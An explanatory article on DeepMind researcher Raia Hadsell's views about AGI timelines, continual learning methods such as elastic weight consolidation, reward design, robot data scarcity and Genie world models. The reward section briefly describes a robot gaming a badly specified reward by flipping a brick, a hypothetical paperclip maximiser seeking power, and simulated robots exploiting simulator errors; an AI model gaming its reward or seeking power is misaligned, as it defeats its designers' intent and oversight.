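# Raia Hadsell on how close artificial general intelligence is and what it still lacks

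## What Hadsell has said about when AGI will arrive

Raia Hadsell is a computer scientist and a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Since 2014 she has worked there towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks people can. She gives no date for AGI's arrival in the published abstracts, transcripts and write-ups of her main talks and interviews, although two of DeepMind's founders, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, regularly say when they expect it. Her most direct remark on timing is in the abstract of a 2022 lecture, where she wrote, without giving a year or a probability, that the dream of AGI "is very slowly becoming a reality".

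Hadsell studied religion and philosophy at Reed College before taking a PhD at New York University with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks. Her thesis was on vision for off-road robots. After research posts at Carnegie Mellon University and SRI International, she joined DeepMind in early 2014. In the biography that accompanies her 2024 keynote, *Learning through AI's winters and springs*, she recalls that DeepMind was then a 50-person start-up that Google had just bought. By 2022 she was directing its robotics research. A speaker biography from MIT Technology Review gives her current title as vice president of research and co-lead of the Frontier AI unit. That unit has roughly a thousand researchers and engineers working on about a hundred projects, according to Air Street Press' *The case for intelligence beyond language* (2026). In August 2026 Google reorganised the laboratory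 and put Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, in charge of Frontier AI research, among other things. Pichai and Hassabis mentioned no new post for Hadsell in the staff messages that announced the change, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

### The terms

Nearly all the systems that Hadsell and her colleagues discuss are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, applies another simple function to the sum, and passes on the output. To train the network, a computer runs examples through it, measures the error in its output, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. The computer repeats this many times, and what the network has learned is stored in its weights.

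A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, usually to predict what comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and shifts its behaviour towards the actions that earned more. When Hadsell joined DeepMind, it was working on Atari games, Go and robots, where a score or a completed task can supply the reward.

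Scaling means improving models by using more data, computing power and larger networks. People who believe that scaling alone leads to AGI can base forecasts on the growth of data centres, but those who think ideas are missing have to guess when someone will have them. Legg takes a middle position. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast episode available as a machine-made transcript, he argued that fixing some weaknesses of current models requires particular kinds of data, while fixing others requires changes to the system's design.

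AGI is the hardest of these terms to define. Legg suggested the name to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted to write a book about machines with broad abilities. (Mark Gubrud had already used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security, though neither Legg nor Goertzel knew that.) Legg meant it as the name of a field of study. Then people began asking when AGI would arrive, and the term came to mean a thing that needed a definition.

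Legg now uses two definitions of AGI. "Minimal AGI" is a system that can do at least the "kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He would test for it in two stages. The system would first attempt a large set of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would rule it out. A team with access to the system's internals would then spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. "Full AGI" must be able to do everything human minds have achieved, including rare feats such as a new theory in physics or a great symphony. Hassabis's definition is close to full AGI. He described AGI to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit.

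### Hadsell's public appearances

The main occasions on which Hadsell has spoken about AGI or the research frontier are these, with the form in which each survives:

- 2019, podcast. Hadsell is one of five interviewees in DeepMind's *AI, Robot*, an episode from the first season of the company's podcast with the mathematician Hannah Fry. It survives as 33 minutes of audio, mostly about robot arms learning simple tasks, and the episode page has no transcript.
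- February 2022, podcast. A post on the forum LessWrong, *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022), has transcribed passages from the second season. Hadsell's part in them is two sentences about where a reinforcement learning system would get its reward.
- April 2022, Alan Turing Lecture, Cambridge. The event programme, King's College, Cambridge's *Alan Turing Lecture* (2022), contains the full abstract. A video of the lecture also exists.
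- 2022, EmTech MIT conference. MIT Technology Review, the organiser, published a speaker biography that gives her title then as senior director of research and robotics. It has no account of what she said on stage.
- May 2024, keynote at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. A title, a short abstract and a video survive. The subtitle is "unexpected truths on the road to AGI".
- April 2026, AI Engineer Europe conference. The organisers published an edited write-up, *How Google DeepMind is researching the next Frontier of AI for Gemini* (2026). There are also independent notes with a few direct quotations, by bsbarkur (2026), in *Frontier AI and the Future of Intelligence*.
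- 2026, Research and Applied AI Summit. The talk survives in the organiser's summary, by Air Street Press.
- Undated, CERN. The abstract of a talk by Hadsell, in *Frontier of Intelligence*, comes with a biography that calls her a UK AI ambassador. The British government appointed her to that role in November 2025, so the text is probably from then or later.

Hadsell may also appear in "Let's get physical", another episode from the February 2022 run of Fry's *Google DeepMind: The Podcast*, but Google DeepMind's page for it names no guests. She is not listed for any of the podcast's ten episodes between June 2025 and March 2026. Even the episode about Genie 3, a system for generating interactive worlds that Hadsell has presented in her own talks, had two other researchers as guests.

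None of the texts above, including other people's write-ups of Hadsell's 2026 talks, contains a year, a range of years or a probability for AGI. This does not show that she has never given a date, because she may have made a spoken forecast that did not appear in an abstract. She has mentioned that the Turing Lecture included some "prognostication about the future of robotics and other AI technologies", and she may also have given a forecast in the ICLR keynote.

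### "Very slowly becoming a reality"

The Turing Lecture abstract is in the first person, so it is better evidence of Hadsell's own view than someone else's summary. She begins with the dream of an AGI that shares people's values, solves their hardest problems and benefits everyone. She writes that this dream is "very slowly becoming a reality", and credits advances in data science and machine learning, along with faster and more efficient computers. The early successes she cites are all scientific: weather forecasting, stabilizing the hot plasma in a fusion reactor, and deciphering ancient texts. Near the end, she says she expects the technology to become "increasingly general, adaptable, and interactive" as "we get closer to AGI".

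"Very slowly" describes the pace of progress toward AGI but not how much progress is still needed. Even slow progress could reach AGI soon if little remained to be done. The phrase would be odd from someone who expected AGI within months of April 2022, but it fits almost any later date.

The second remark is a bit more informative because it describes AGI as something people approach gradually, with the benefits growing along the way. On the podcast six weeks earlier, Hassabis had also expected incremental progress, "and then a threshold will be crossed". Hadsell doesn't mention a threshold, but this is only weak evidence that she doubts there is one, since the text is a single paragraph advertising a lecture.

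It is also unclear what exactly was becoming a reality. An AGI that shares human values and benefits everyone is much more than a system that matches people on cognitive tasks. A model could pass both stages of Legg's test and still fall short of the dream described in the abstract, for instance by being dangerous or by enriching only its owners, so a date for passing the test would not tell us when that dream will be achieved.

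Her later wording is more urgent, though no more precise. The abstract of the 2024 keynote describes the field as being at "an inflection point". In the CERN abstract, Hadsell writes that "we are on the precipice of unlocking more advances in these areas", but she is referring to simulated physics, models of species and climate, and robotics, so the sentence is not a forecast of AGI. The closest thing to a timeline in the 2026 material is Air Street Press's report that, on her account, the next decade of progress runs through systems other than language. That phrasing is the organiser's, and it concerns where progress will come from, so it is compatible with AGI arriving early in the decade, late in it, or after it.

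### The forecasts of Legg and Hassabis

Legg and Hassabis both gave forecasts in the same podcast season in which Hadsell expressed doubts about reward. Legg told Fry in February 2022 that he had always felt that "somewhere around 2030-ish it was about a 50-50 chance", and that this still seemed reasonable. He added that if AGI did not come within a decade, it might come in three decades or so. Hassabis said in March that he "wouldn't be super surprised" to see it "in the next decade or two", which puts it between 2032 and 2042.

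Legg's forecast has hardly changed since. In the December 2025 episode, Fry asked whether he still gave even odds of AGI by 2028. He said yes, adding that he meant minimal AGI and that the figure was on his blog in 2009. That date is slightly earlier than the "2030-ish" he gave in 2022, when he did not say which kind of AGI he meant. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be 2031 to 2034 counting from 2028, and he agreed when Fry asked if it would come within a decade.

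Hassabis's forecast has changed a great deal, most of all in 2026. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 followed the change over the year in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he thought AGI very likely within five years and called computing power the largest bottleneck. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he told reporters in May that he still broadly expected it around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible, because he was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take one. By August, when he handed over the daily running of DeepMind and became its chair, he was telling staff that AGI felt "close at hand".

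Hassabis's most recent forecast, from October 2026, is two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. He gave it to Ben Cohen of *The Wall Street Journal*, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), and Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported the same figure. These reports all come from that interview, so they count as a single piece of evidence. Hassabis has not obviously lowered his standard for AGI to make this forecast. InternetUA reported that he insists AGI must reason consistently and come up with original ideas, and he told Fry in 2022 that original ideas were among the signs he was watching for.

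Hadsell's own forecast can't be inferred from these numbers. She probably takes short timelines seriously, since she helps run a large research unit at the laboratory Legg and Hassabis founded, has worked alongside both for more than a decade, and presumably sees much of the same unpublished work. But the two founders have never agreed on a timeline, so there is no single DeepMind date to attribute to her. In 2022 Hassabis was the more cautious of the two. On their latest statements he is the bolder, expecting a system with the full set of human cognitive abilities by about 2029, while Legg's figures put full AGI in the early 2030s. Legg's forecast is ten months older, however, and may have changed.

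Hadsell also does not simply follow the views of senior colleagues. In the 2022 podcast she questioned whether reinforcement learning alone could lead to AGI, as David Silver, one of the laboratory's leading researchers, had proposed. They disagreed about how to reach AGI, and people who disagree about that often disagree about how long it will take.

When Legg asks people why their dates for AGI differ from his, he often finds that they define AGI differently, and sometimes he agrees with them about what will actually happen. The Turing Lecture abstract describes a hope for what AGI will do but gives no test for when it has arrived. Attributing a colleague's date to Hadsell would therefore mean attributing the colleague's definition to her as well, and her published remarks give no grounds for choosing among Legg's minimal definition, his full one and Hassabis's.

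## Continual learning as a missing ability

Continual learning means learning new things one after another while keeping and reusing what one already knows. Hadsell worked on this problem for much of her first decade at DeepMind, and early on she called it a key obstacle to human-level AI. Today's large language models still mostly lack this ability because their weights stop changing before release.

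Hadsell, Rao and colleagues pointed out in *Embracing Change* (2020) that most AI research relies on fixed datasets, while animals learn from "a continuous stream of correlated data". "Correlated" here means that experiences close together in time resemble each other. Someone who spends a morning playing tennis, for example, gets hours of tennis and no chess. Ordinary training avoids this by shuffling the examples.

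Engineers have three ways to get a system to handle many tasks without continual learning:

- **Multitask learning.** The network trains on data from all the tasks mixed together. It forgets nothing, because every adjustment to the weights has to suit all the tasks at once. But the engineers need all the data at the start, or must store old data and replay it. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, objected that the store would have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks.
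- **Retraining from scratch.** Whenever something new comes up, engineers add it to the old data and train a fresh network on everything. This works, but they pay for the whole training run again each time.
- **Notes in the context.** A language model's context is the text it receives with each request. The model can write down what it has found out and read the notes back later. Its weights stay the same, so deleting the notes deletes the learning, and a skill that is hard to put into words may never get into them.

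### "A key obstacle"

The abstract of *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) begins with the claim that learning sequences of tasks "remains a key obstacle to achieving human-level intelligence". The learning they had in mind requires a system both to avoid forgetting and to use its old knowledge on the new task. Hadsell, the last of the paper's eight authors, opened the abstract of a talk at Imperial College London with the same sentence. For a talk at Oxford, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments*, she wrote that forgetting was becoming more relevant "as we move beyond static datasets towards AGI systems that learn online", meaning from experience as it arrives. She was also an author of the paper by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, which calls the lack of continual learning algorithms "a key barrier" to AGI. The phrases "a key obstacle" and "a key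 barrier" leave room for other obstacles.

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of an old skill when a neural network trains on a new one. It happens because both tasks use the same weights, and training adjusts them to improve performance on the new task without accounting for the old one.

Hadsell's favourite illustration was the video game Pong. In *How DeepMind is Reinventing the Robot*, Chivers quotes her describing an agent that beat the computer 20 to zero in every game. If the researchers changed its weights a little, for example by training it on Breakout or Pac-Man, "the performance will—boop!—go off a cliff", and the agent would lose 20 to zero every time. The magazine IEEE Spectrum published the article in October 2021, but Hadsell says on her website that the interview took place almost two years earlier, just before the pandemic, and warns that the research may have "a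 whiff of 2019".

An obvious fix is to save a separate set of weights for each task and load the right set when needed. Chivers writes that this is not enough for a robot, because its builders can't list in advance every task it will meet and, with separate weights, nothing it learns on one task helps with another.

Hadsell also speculated, according to an essay by Chivers in UnHerd, that people may remember nothing of their first years because a young brain has dense, weak connections that cannot hold on to memories of events. "Everything is connected and nothing is protected", she said. Some evidence suggests that adult brains keep skills by protecting connections. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite experiments in which mice learned a skill, certain synapses grew and stayed enlarged for months, and the mice lost the skill when researchers erased that growth. These experiments don't show that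 a lack of protection is why people forget their infancy.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues took the mouse results as a model for elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a training method that makes the weights that matter most to earlier tasks harder to change. It has four steps:

1. Train the network on task A as usual and record where each weight ends up.
2. Estimate how much task A depends on each weight. To do this, run the trained network on task A, measure how strongly a tiny change in the weight would alter the log-probability of the network's output, square the result and average it over many examples. The average, F, is one entry of what statisticians call the Fisher information matrix.
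3. Train on task B, but add a penalty for moving weights away from their recorded values.
4. Before task C, compute F again for task B and add a second penalty.

With the penalty, the quantity that training minimises is

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

where L_B is the error on task B, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and the starred θ is its value at the end of task A. The number λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old position, and F sets the stiffness of the spring.

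For example, a network might have two weights, both at 1 when task A ends. Task B's error is ½θ² for each weight, so it is lowest when both are 0. If λ is 1, and F is 10 for the weight that matters more to task A and 0.1 for the other, each weight settles where the pull toward 0 balances the pull toward 1, at θ = F/(1 + F). The important weight stops at about 0.91, near its task A value, and the unimportant one moves to about 0.09, near the best value for task B.

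If the penalty is also a fair estimate of the damage to task A, ordinary training, which takes both weights to 0, raises task A's error by 5.05. EWC raises it by only 0.08 and still cuts task B's error from 1 to 0.42. Two equal springs with the same total stiffness would do worse on both tasks. Both weights would stop at 0.83, raising task A's error by 0.14 and cutting task B's only to 0.70.

The method relies on large networks having many settings of the weights that perform equally well. One that suits task B is therefore probably close to the one found for task A. The method can also be justified statistically, by treating what the network learned from task A as a probability distribution over the weights and using it as the starting assumption for task B. The exact distribution is too complicated to compute, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the old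 value and narrow where F is large.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made each new task by choosing a random order and shuffling the pixels of every image into it, so the task was as hard as the original but needed a different solution. The network trained on each task for a set time and never saw that task's data again. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell as soon as the second began. With equally stiff springs, the network remembered the first task better but could not properly learn the second, as in the two-weight example. With EWC, it learned both, and its error rate grew only modestly as more tasks followed. Earlier methods had managed at most two such tasks.

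The Atari test was harder. The researchers drew sets of ten games from 19 that a standard agent can learn to play at human level. The agent played each game for a long stretch before switching, in random order, and returned to earlier games. Scores for each game ranged from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Agents with ordinary training never totaled more than 1, because they could play only one game at a time. Agents with EWC learned several games, and DeepMind (2017) reported that their scores rose steadily up to 500 million frames of play. The same announcement called catastrophic forgetting "not an insurmountable challenge".

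The agent achieved this by combining EWC with a module that inferred which game it was playing, a separate short-term memory for each game, and a small number of weights reserved for each one. It still scored lower than ten separate networks, each trained on a single game.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues traced part of the shortfall to F. They added random noise only to weights that were irrelevant according to F, which should not have affected the agent's play. This noise did as much harm as noise that was merely tolerable according to F, so EWC was failing to protect some weights that the agent still needed for the old game.

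### Adding networks and compressing them

EWC also leaves fewer weights free to move after each task, because every task adds springs and the network's size is fixed. Chivers compared this to ageing, in that the system gains skills but gets slower at learning new ones.

Rusu and colleagues had avoided this problem earlier in 2016 by letting the network grow. A progressive network starts as one ordinary network, called a column. For each new task, the researchers freeze the existing columns and add another with random weights. Each layer of the new column receives the output of the layer before it and, through trainable side connections, the output of the corresponding layer in every older column. The new column can use or ignore the old features but can't change them, so the design makes forgetting impossible.

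To measure how much the old columns helped, Rusu and colleagues trained networks on up to three Atari games and then on one of 12 others. They compared the average score during training with that of a network trained only on the new game. The old columns helped in 8 of the 12 games and hurt in 2. Fine-tuning, which continues to train the old network on the new game, helped in 5. The average advantage over fine-tuning was small, however, with four-column progressive networks averaging 141% of the single-game score and fine-tuned networks 133%.

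The drawback is that the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks. Someone must also specify the task so that the network uses the right column.

In *Progress & Compress* (2018), Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, again including Hadsell, tried to get the benefits of both methods with just two columns. In the "progress" phase, an active column learns the new task freely while drawing on a frozen "knowledge base" through side connections. In the "compress" phase, the knowledge base learns to imitate the active column's outputs, while a form of EWC protects its older skills. The researchers compared the two phases to day and night, with sleep as the time when the brain stores what it has learned.

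They also changed EWC so that the constraints from old tasks stop accumulating. "Online EWC" keeps one running total of each weight's importance, and multiplies the old total by a number γ slightly below 1 before adding each new task. In a test with 50 alphabets, they set γ to 0.95 for online EWC, so the first alphabet's contribution to the total falls to about 8% of its original value by the time the network has learned the fiftieth. The system still forgets gradually, in a way that the researchers control.

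In that test, the network learned to recognise the characters of 50 alphabets, one alphabet after another. A "pass" is one trip through all 50.

| Method | Average accuracy after one pass | After five passes | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each alphabet | 88.3% | not tested | 5.7 million |
| Progressive networks | 86.5% | not tested | 108 million |
| Progress & Compress | 70.3% | 82.8% | 0.66 million |
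| Online EWC | 70.0% | 79.2% | 0.45 million |
| EWC | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| Fine-tuning | 26.2% | 60.7% | 0.22 million |

Progress & Compress comes within six points of separate networks at about an eighth of their size, but only after training on every alphabet five times. After one pass, which is closer to true continual learning, it is 18 points behind and no better than online EWC. It also needs to be given the points where one task ends and the next begins, which a robot or an assistant in daily use would often have to detect on its own.

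### Remembering is not generalising

The roboticist Alan Winfield raised a different objection to EWC in 2017. He argued that the method did not bring AGI much closer, because remembering several tasks is not the same as generalising from one to another.

Winfield was right about EWC, and Schwarz and colleagues later found worse results on Atari games than the objection implied. After learning other games, a network with EWC reached only 50 to 55% of a fresh network's score on a new one, because its old knowledge interfered. Schwarz and colleagues blamed the accumulation of constraints, but the score was already 55% after one earlier game and still 54% after five, so most of the harm came with the first set of constraints. On mazes that closely resembled one another, EWC did help with new tasks, though less than other methods did.

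Hadsell would almost certainly have agreed with Winfield's standard, because the "key obstacle" sentence already included transfer as well as memory. According to a biography for a 2019 talk (SlidesLive, 2019), agents with superhuman skill at one task "often cannot transfer that performance to additional tasks".

The other two methods partly solve this problem. With Progress & Compress, the active column reached 125 to 129% of a fresh network's score on a new Atari game, no matter how many games came before, as long as the researchers reset the column each time. This shows transfer between quite different games. But the agent still needed tens of millions of frames of practice on each new game, whereas a person who has played Pong can make a decent start on Breakout within minutes. None of these experiments tested whether an agent could combine two old skills to do something it had never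 trained on.

Large language models have since gone much further towards generalising between tasks, without continual learning. Their developers train them on an enormous mixture of text, which is closer to multitask learning. This somewhat weakens the 2016 claim, because it shows that a system can become very general without learning its tasks in sequence. The obstacle remains, however, because people keep learning in a new job, and an artificial general intelligence would need to do the same.

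### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) attributes this to deep learning's difficulty adapting to changing data, which leads people in almost all applications to restrict learning to a training phase and then turn it off. Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning. A network can lose it even when its old skills don't need to be preserved, so preventing forgetting would not be enough for continual learning.

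The researcher Stephanie Chan gave a keynote on continual learning at CoLLAS 2025, a conference on lifelong learning, and again at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026. In the abstract of *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan notes that researchers often call continual learning "a major missing component" of modern models. Chan thinks it may arrive soon and is concerned with what happens then. Many methods for testing and aligning AI assume that a model stays the same. If a model keeps learning from its users, a safety test from January may not describe the model they are using in March.

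Researchers are also building tests for continual learning. Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, argued that ordinary benchmarks can't measure whether an agent improves with experience because they treat each question separately. In Asawa's Continual Learning Bench, an agent repeatedly queries an unfamiliar database and has to adapt when its structure changes. Agents fail both by managing their memory badly and by not adapting. Asawa plans to include methods that change the weights, so the benchmark may eventually show whether good notes can make up for fixed weights.

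Newer designs do better than EWC on the older tests. *Dynamic nested hierarchies* (2026) proposes a network that changes its own structure as it learns, and uses EWC as a baseline. After ten tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, EWC averages 51.3% accuracy, and its accuracy on earlier tasks has dropped by about 16 points. The paper also tests language models with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, where the new design beats its predecessor by two to three points. These tests measure fixed knowledge and reasoning, so the gain is not evidence that a language model can keep learning without forgetting.

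Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years assumes that someone will soon close the remaining gaps. Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a test of original thought that Hassabis proposed in February. An AI would receive only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and have to derive Einstein's results of 1905. A model with fixed weights could in principle pass by reasoning at length from what it already knows. But Hassabis's definition of AGI also includes the human ability to learn on the job, so his forecast requires continual learning, or a very good substitute for it, by about 2029.

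Hadsell has published little about continual learning since 2023. A 2022 biography from MIT Technology Review still gave it as the focus of her research. The biography in the University of Edinburgh's *Beyond chatbots*, written after she became a vice president, lists it among the contributions of a past decade. The write-up of her April 2026 talk doesn't mention it, and neither does the description of her September 2026 session, MIT Technology Review's *The Industrialization of Intelligence* (2026). In Air Street Press' *Announcing Raia Hadsell (Google DeepMind) at RAAIS 2026*, the organisers of a June summit, rather than Hadsell, called forgetting "one of the deepest obstacles" to AI that improves over time. She may now think the problem is less important, or she may say less about it only because she runs a large organisation and speaks about its current projects.

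## Rewards, robots and simulated worlds

In an episode of DeepMind's podcast from 15 February 2022, Hadsell expressed doubts about Silver's proposal to reach AGI through reinforcement learning alone. The LessWrong post *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* transcribes part of the episode. Fry introduced Hadsell's objection right after introducing *Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper that Silver co-authored, and then put the objection to Silver herself. The programme notes, DeepMind's *The road to AGI* (2022), don't list Hadsell as an interviewee, so her remark may come from an interview for another episode.

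Silver's argument has roughly four steps:

1. An agent acts in an environment and changes its behaviour to earn more reward.
2. If the environment is complex, earning a lot of reward takes many different abilities.
3. An agent that becomes good enough at earning reward will therefore acquire those abilities, even if nobody trains them separately.
4. There are learning algorithms powerful enough to get an agent that far.

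One of Silver's examples was an AI that sails boats. Even if its only reward came from winning ocean races, it would have to read the waves, forecast the weather and anticipate its rivals. Silver admitted he could not guarantee that sufficiently powerful algorithms exist. He called the idea a hypothesis, and said that a possible path to AGI was reason enough to "try really really hard".

Hadsell asked "where do we get that reward from". She said that rewards are hard to design, and that it is hard to imagine one "so all-consuming that it would drive learning everything else". An Atari game comes with a score, but a robot's engineers have to invent one, and the robot can exploit a poorly designed score. If a robot that should stack bricks earns reward for raising the underside of a brick, it can turn the brick over instead of stacking it.

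Silver thought the question was "slightly off the mark". He answered that "we can put almost any reward into the system" and that amazing things will happen if the environment is complex enough. He expected many forms of intelligence, each with the abilities its target requires.

If Silver is right, nobody has to find the single all-consuming reward that Hadsell could not imagine. But what an agent learns would then depend on its environment. A chess program that sees only the board can win every game without learning what a cup is, because cups never affect its reward. Silver's answer also doesn't help an engineer who wants a robot to do one particular job and still needs a reward for it. And a collection of specialists would not meet Legg's definitions of AGI, which apply to a single system.

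A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out a safety problem. If almost any reward produces intelligence, a reward for making paperclips would too, and the resulting system might seek power to make more of them. When Silver returned to the podcast in April 2025, he gave a different account of where rewards should come from. A person would state a goal, such as being healthier, and the system would turn it into numbers to optimise, such as resting heart rate. Fry objected that the lowest possible heart rate is zero. Silver replied that the system should change its numbers when people show discomfort, and added that "we're not there yet".

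This is a better answer to Hadsell than the one from 2022 because it explains where the reward comes from. It also supports part of her argument, since a system that adjusts its goals to people's distress must already understand distress fairly well, so some of its intelligence has to come before the reward.

Hadsell's own research gave her practical grounds for doubt. A 2017 paper listed on her website describes agents that learned to find their way through 3D mazes. They needed far less experience when they also had to estimate depth and recognise places they had already visited. These extra tasks gave them something to learn from even when they received no reward. The result shows that the algorithms of the time learned inefficiently from reward alone. It doesn't refute Silver, whose claim is about what reward could achieve with a good enough algorithm.

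### Whether AGI needs a body

Grounding means tying a system's knowledge to perception and action in the world, not only to text. Embodiment means having a body, real or simulated, through which a system senses and acts, so that its actions change what it senses next. A factory arm that replays a recorded movement has a body but no grounded knowledge, while a model that learns from captioned videos connects the word "cup" with how cups look, even though it has no body.

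A 2018 project by Hadsell and her colleagues falls between these cases. They trained an agent to navigate Paris using only Google Street View photographs. Their abstract describes an internal representation of space "grounded by recognisable landmarks". The agent could choose where to go and saw a new view after each move, but it had no physical body.

The surviving record doesn't show whether Hadsell thinks AGI needs a body or only that robots are a good test of intelligence. The strongest wording is in the description of DeepMind's 2022 robotics episode *Let's get physical*, which promises to explore "why physical intelligence is a necessary part of intelligence". The description lists Hadsell first among five interviewees, so she took part, but the wording is the programme's advertising. On its own website, DeepMind advertised the episode more cautiously, promising to find out "if having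 a body is an important part of intelligence".

In July 2022 Hadsell gave a talk called "Embodied AGI and The Future of Robotics" at the annual meeting of UCL NeuroAI, a research community at University College London. The programme has no abstract for the talk, so "Embodied AGI" could mean either that AGI must have a body or just AGI in a robot. The notes to two podcasts from August 2019 don't settle the question. Those to DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) use "embodied AI" for robot arms that learn to pick up plastic bricks, and those to Brain Inspired's *BI 045 Raia Hadsell* (2019) use it as another word for robots.

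Hadsell may not think that AGI needs a body. In an April 2026 talk, she said that her unit thinks about the future of artificial intelligence, of human intelligence "and even robotics intelligence as well". Someone who believed that AGI had to be a robot would probably not add robots as an extra. But this was an aside in a spoken introduction, so it is weak evidence.

### Why robot data is scarce

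Nobody had already collected the data needed to train robots, a problem that mostly didn't arise for language models. Chivers reports that Hadsell compared robotics with Go, where hundreds of processors can simulate thousands of games in a few minutes. A robot that takes three seconds to pick up a cup can try only 20 times a minute. At that rate, a million attempts take about 35 days nonstop, and a billion take 95 years. Chivers wrote in UnHerd, about the same interview, that billions of attempts would take centuries.

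A hundred robots could make a million attempts in a little over eight hours. But they would only be learning to pick up cups, and a general-purpose robot also has to handle shirts, doors and stairs. Mistakes also do more damage. A walking robot that falls over a thousand times ends up badly dented, whereas an image classifier can get its first million pictures wrong without harm.

According to Semafor's *DeepMind deepens push into robotics* (2025), DeepMind's robotics chief said in 2021 that robotics was ten years behind the rest of AI, partly because data was so hard to gather. Semafor doesn't name the chief, but it may have been Hadsell, whom Chivers called the head of the robotics lab in October 2021.

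The usual remedy is to practise in a simulator such as MuJoCo, where engineers specify the shapes and masses of objects and the program calculates how they move. Simulated robots can run faster than real ones and never break. But the simulation is always somewhat wrong about things like friction, and the robot learns to exploit or rely on the errors. Tan (2024), a senior researcher on DeepMind's robotics team, wrote in the abstract of the talk *Learning Robotic Locomotion* that controllers trained in simulation "often underperform in real-world applications". Roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap.

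By June 2026 Hadsell was presenting efficient learning as the frontier of robotics, according to Air Street Press. Its summary ranks the sources of robot data by cost. Teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task, is expensive and covers few situations, while physics simulators are cheaper. Internet video is plentiful and would be the most valuable source to learn from directly, but it doesn't record the forces or motor commands behind each movement. World models are now another source of robot data.

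### World models and Genie

A world model predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. To produce training experience, the model generates a first frame from an image or a text prompt. An agent looks at the frame and chooses an action, such as moving its hand to the left. The model then predicts the next frame from the action and the earlier frames, and the cycle repeats for as long as the simulated world stays coherent. Each cycle yields an observation, an action and a result, as a robot would record in a real room. Nobody has to program the physics, because the model has learned from video how things usually move.

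Hadsell traced this work to DeepMind's years with Atari, Go, StarCraft and MuJoCo. Over time, she said, the researchers turned from training the agent to creating "an infinite environment" for it. Silver's argument in 2022 relied on something similar, an environment rich enough for almost any reward to work, though Hadsell did not make that connection on stage.

DeepMind trained Genie 1 in 2023 on 2D platform games. It could generate a small game from a request and, more importantly, respond to left and right controls, which an ordinary video generator does not do. Each world lasted only a few seconds. Genie 2 generated 3D worlds, but it was still too slow for real-time play, and its scenes did not look realistic.

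Genie 3 runs in real time, looks much more like the real world and stays consistent for several minutes. Hadsell tested its memory in a world made of origami, where she could run in one direction for a minute, run back and find everything "exactly as it was at the beginning". In another demonstration, she walked along a simulated muddy lane in Kent, looked down, and saw that she had a body and that the water moved around it. She could also change a world immediately by typing a new prompt while inside it.

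For training an agent, a simulated world's memory matters more than its picture quality. If a cup disappears whenever the agent looks away, the agent can't learn to put it down and come back for it. Speed matters less for an agent than for a human player, because the agent can wait for the next frame, but a slow model allows fewer attempts in the same time.

In May 2026 the team connected Genie to Street View, whose photographs Hadsell's navigation agent had used eight years earlier. The researchers turn a panorama into a short video, add changes such as winter weather, and use the result as the opening frames of a Genie world. Air Street Press describes a walk across the Golden Gate Bridge and then a dive underwater, during which the bridge keeps its shape. The simulation starts from a real place, but Genie still generates what follows.

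Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced Genie 3's successor in *Genie 4* on 27 October, with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) noted Google's acknowledgement that objects and visual details can still drift over time. Google calls Genie 4 a "key stepping stone" to AGI, but TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* objected that creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean an AI understands the real one. The objection is fair against treating Genie itself as nearly intelligent, but weaker against using it to train other systems, because the model then only has to be accurate about what the agent needs to learn.

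### A brain and a spine

DeepMind splits robot control into two parts, which Air Street Press compares to a brain and a spine. The brain interprets the scene and plans, while the spine handles fast, fine movements that would take too long if every correction went through the brain. When a robot clears a table, the brain selects which cup to take and where to put it, and the spine keeps adjusting the grip.

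In June 2026 the brain was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a version of Google's Gemini model tuned for spatial understanding and using software tools. It can pick out individual objects in a cluttered scene. A separate vision-language-action model serves as the spine, turning camera images and the brain's instructions into motor commands.

Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, shows why a robot's brain needs more than a sense of space. To read a small gauge, the system had to call a tool to magnify the dial and then reason about where the needle pointed, two steps that a person takes without noticing they are separate.

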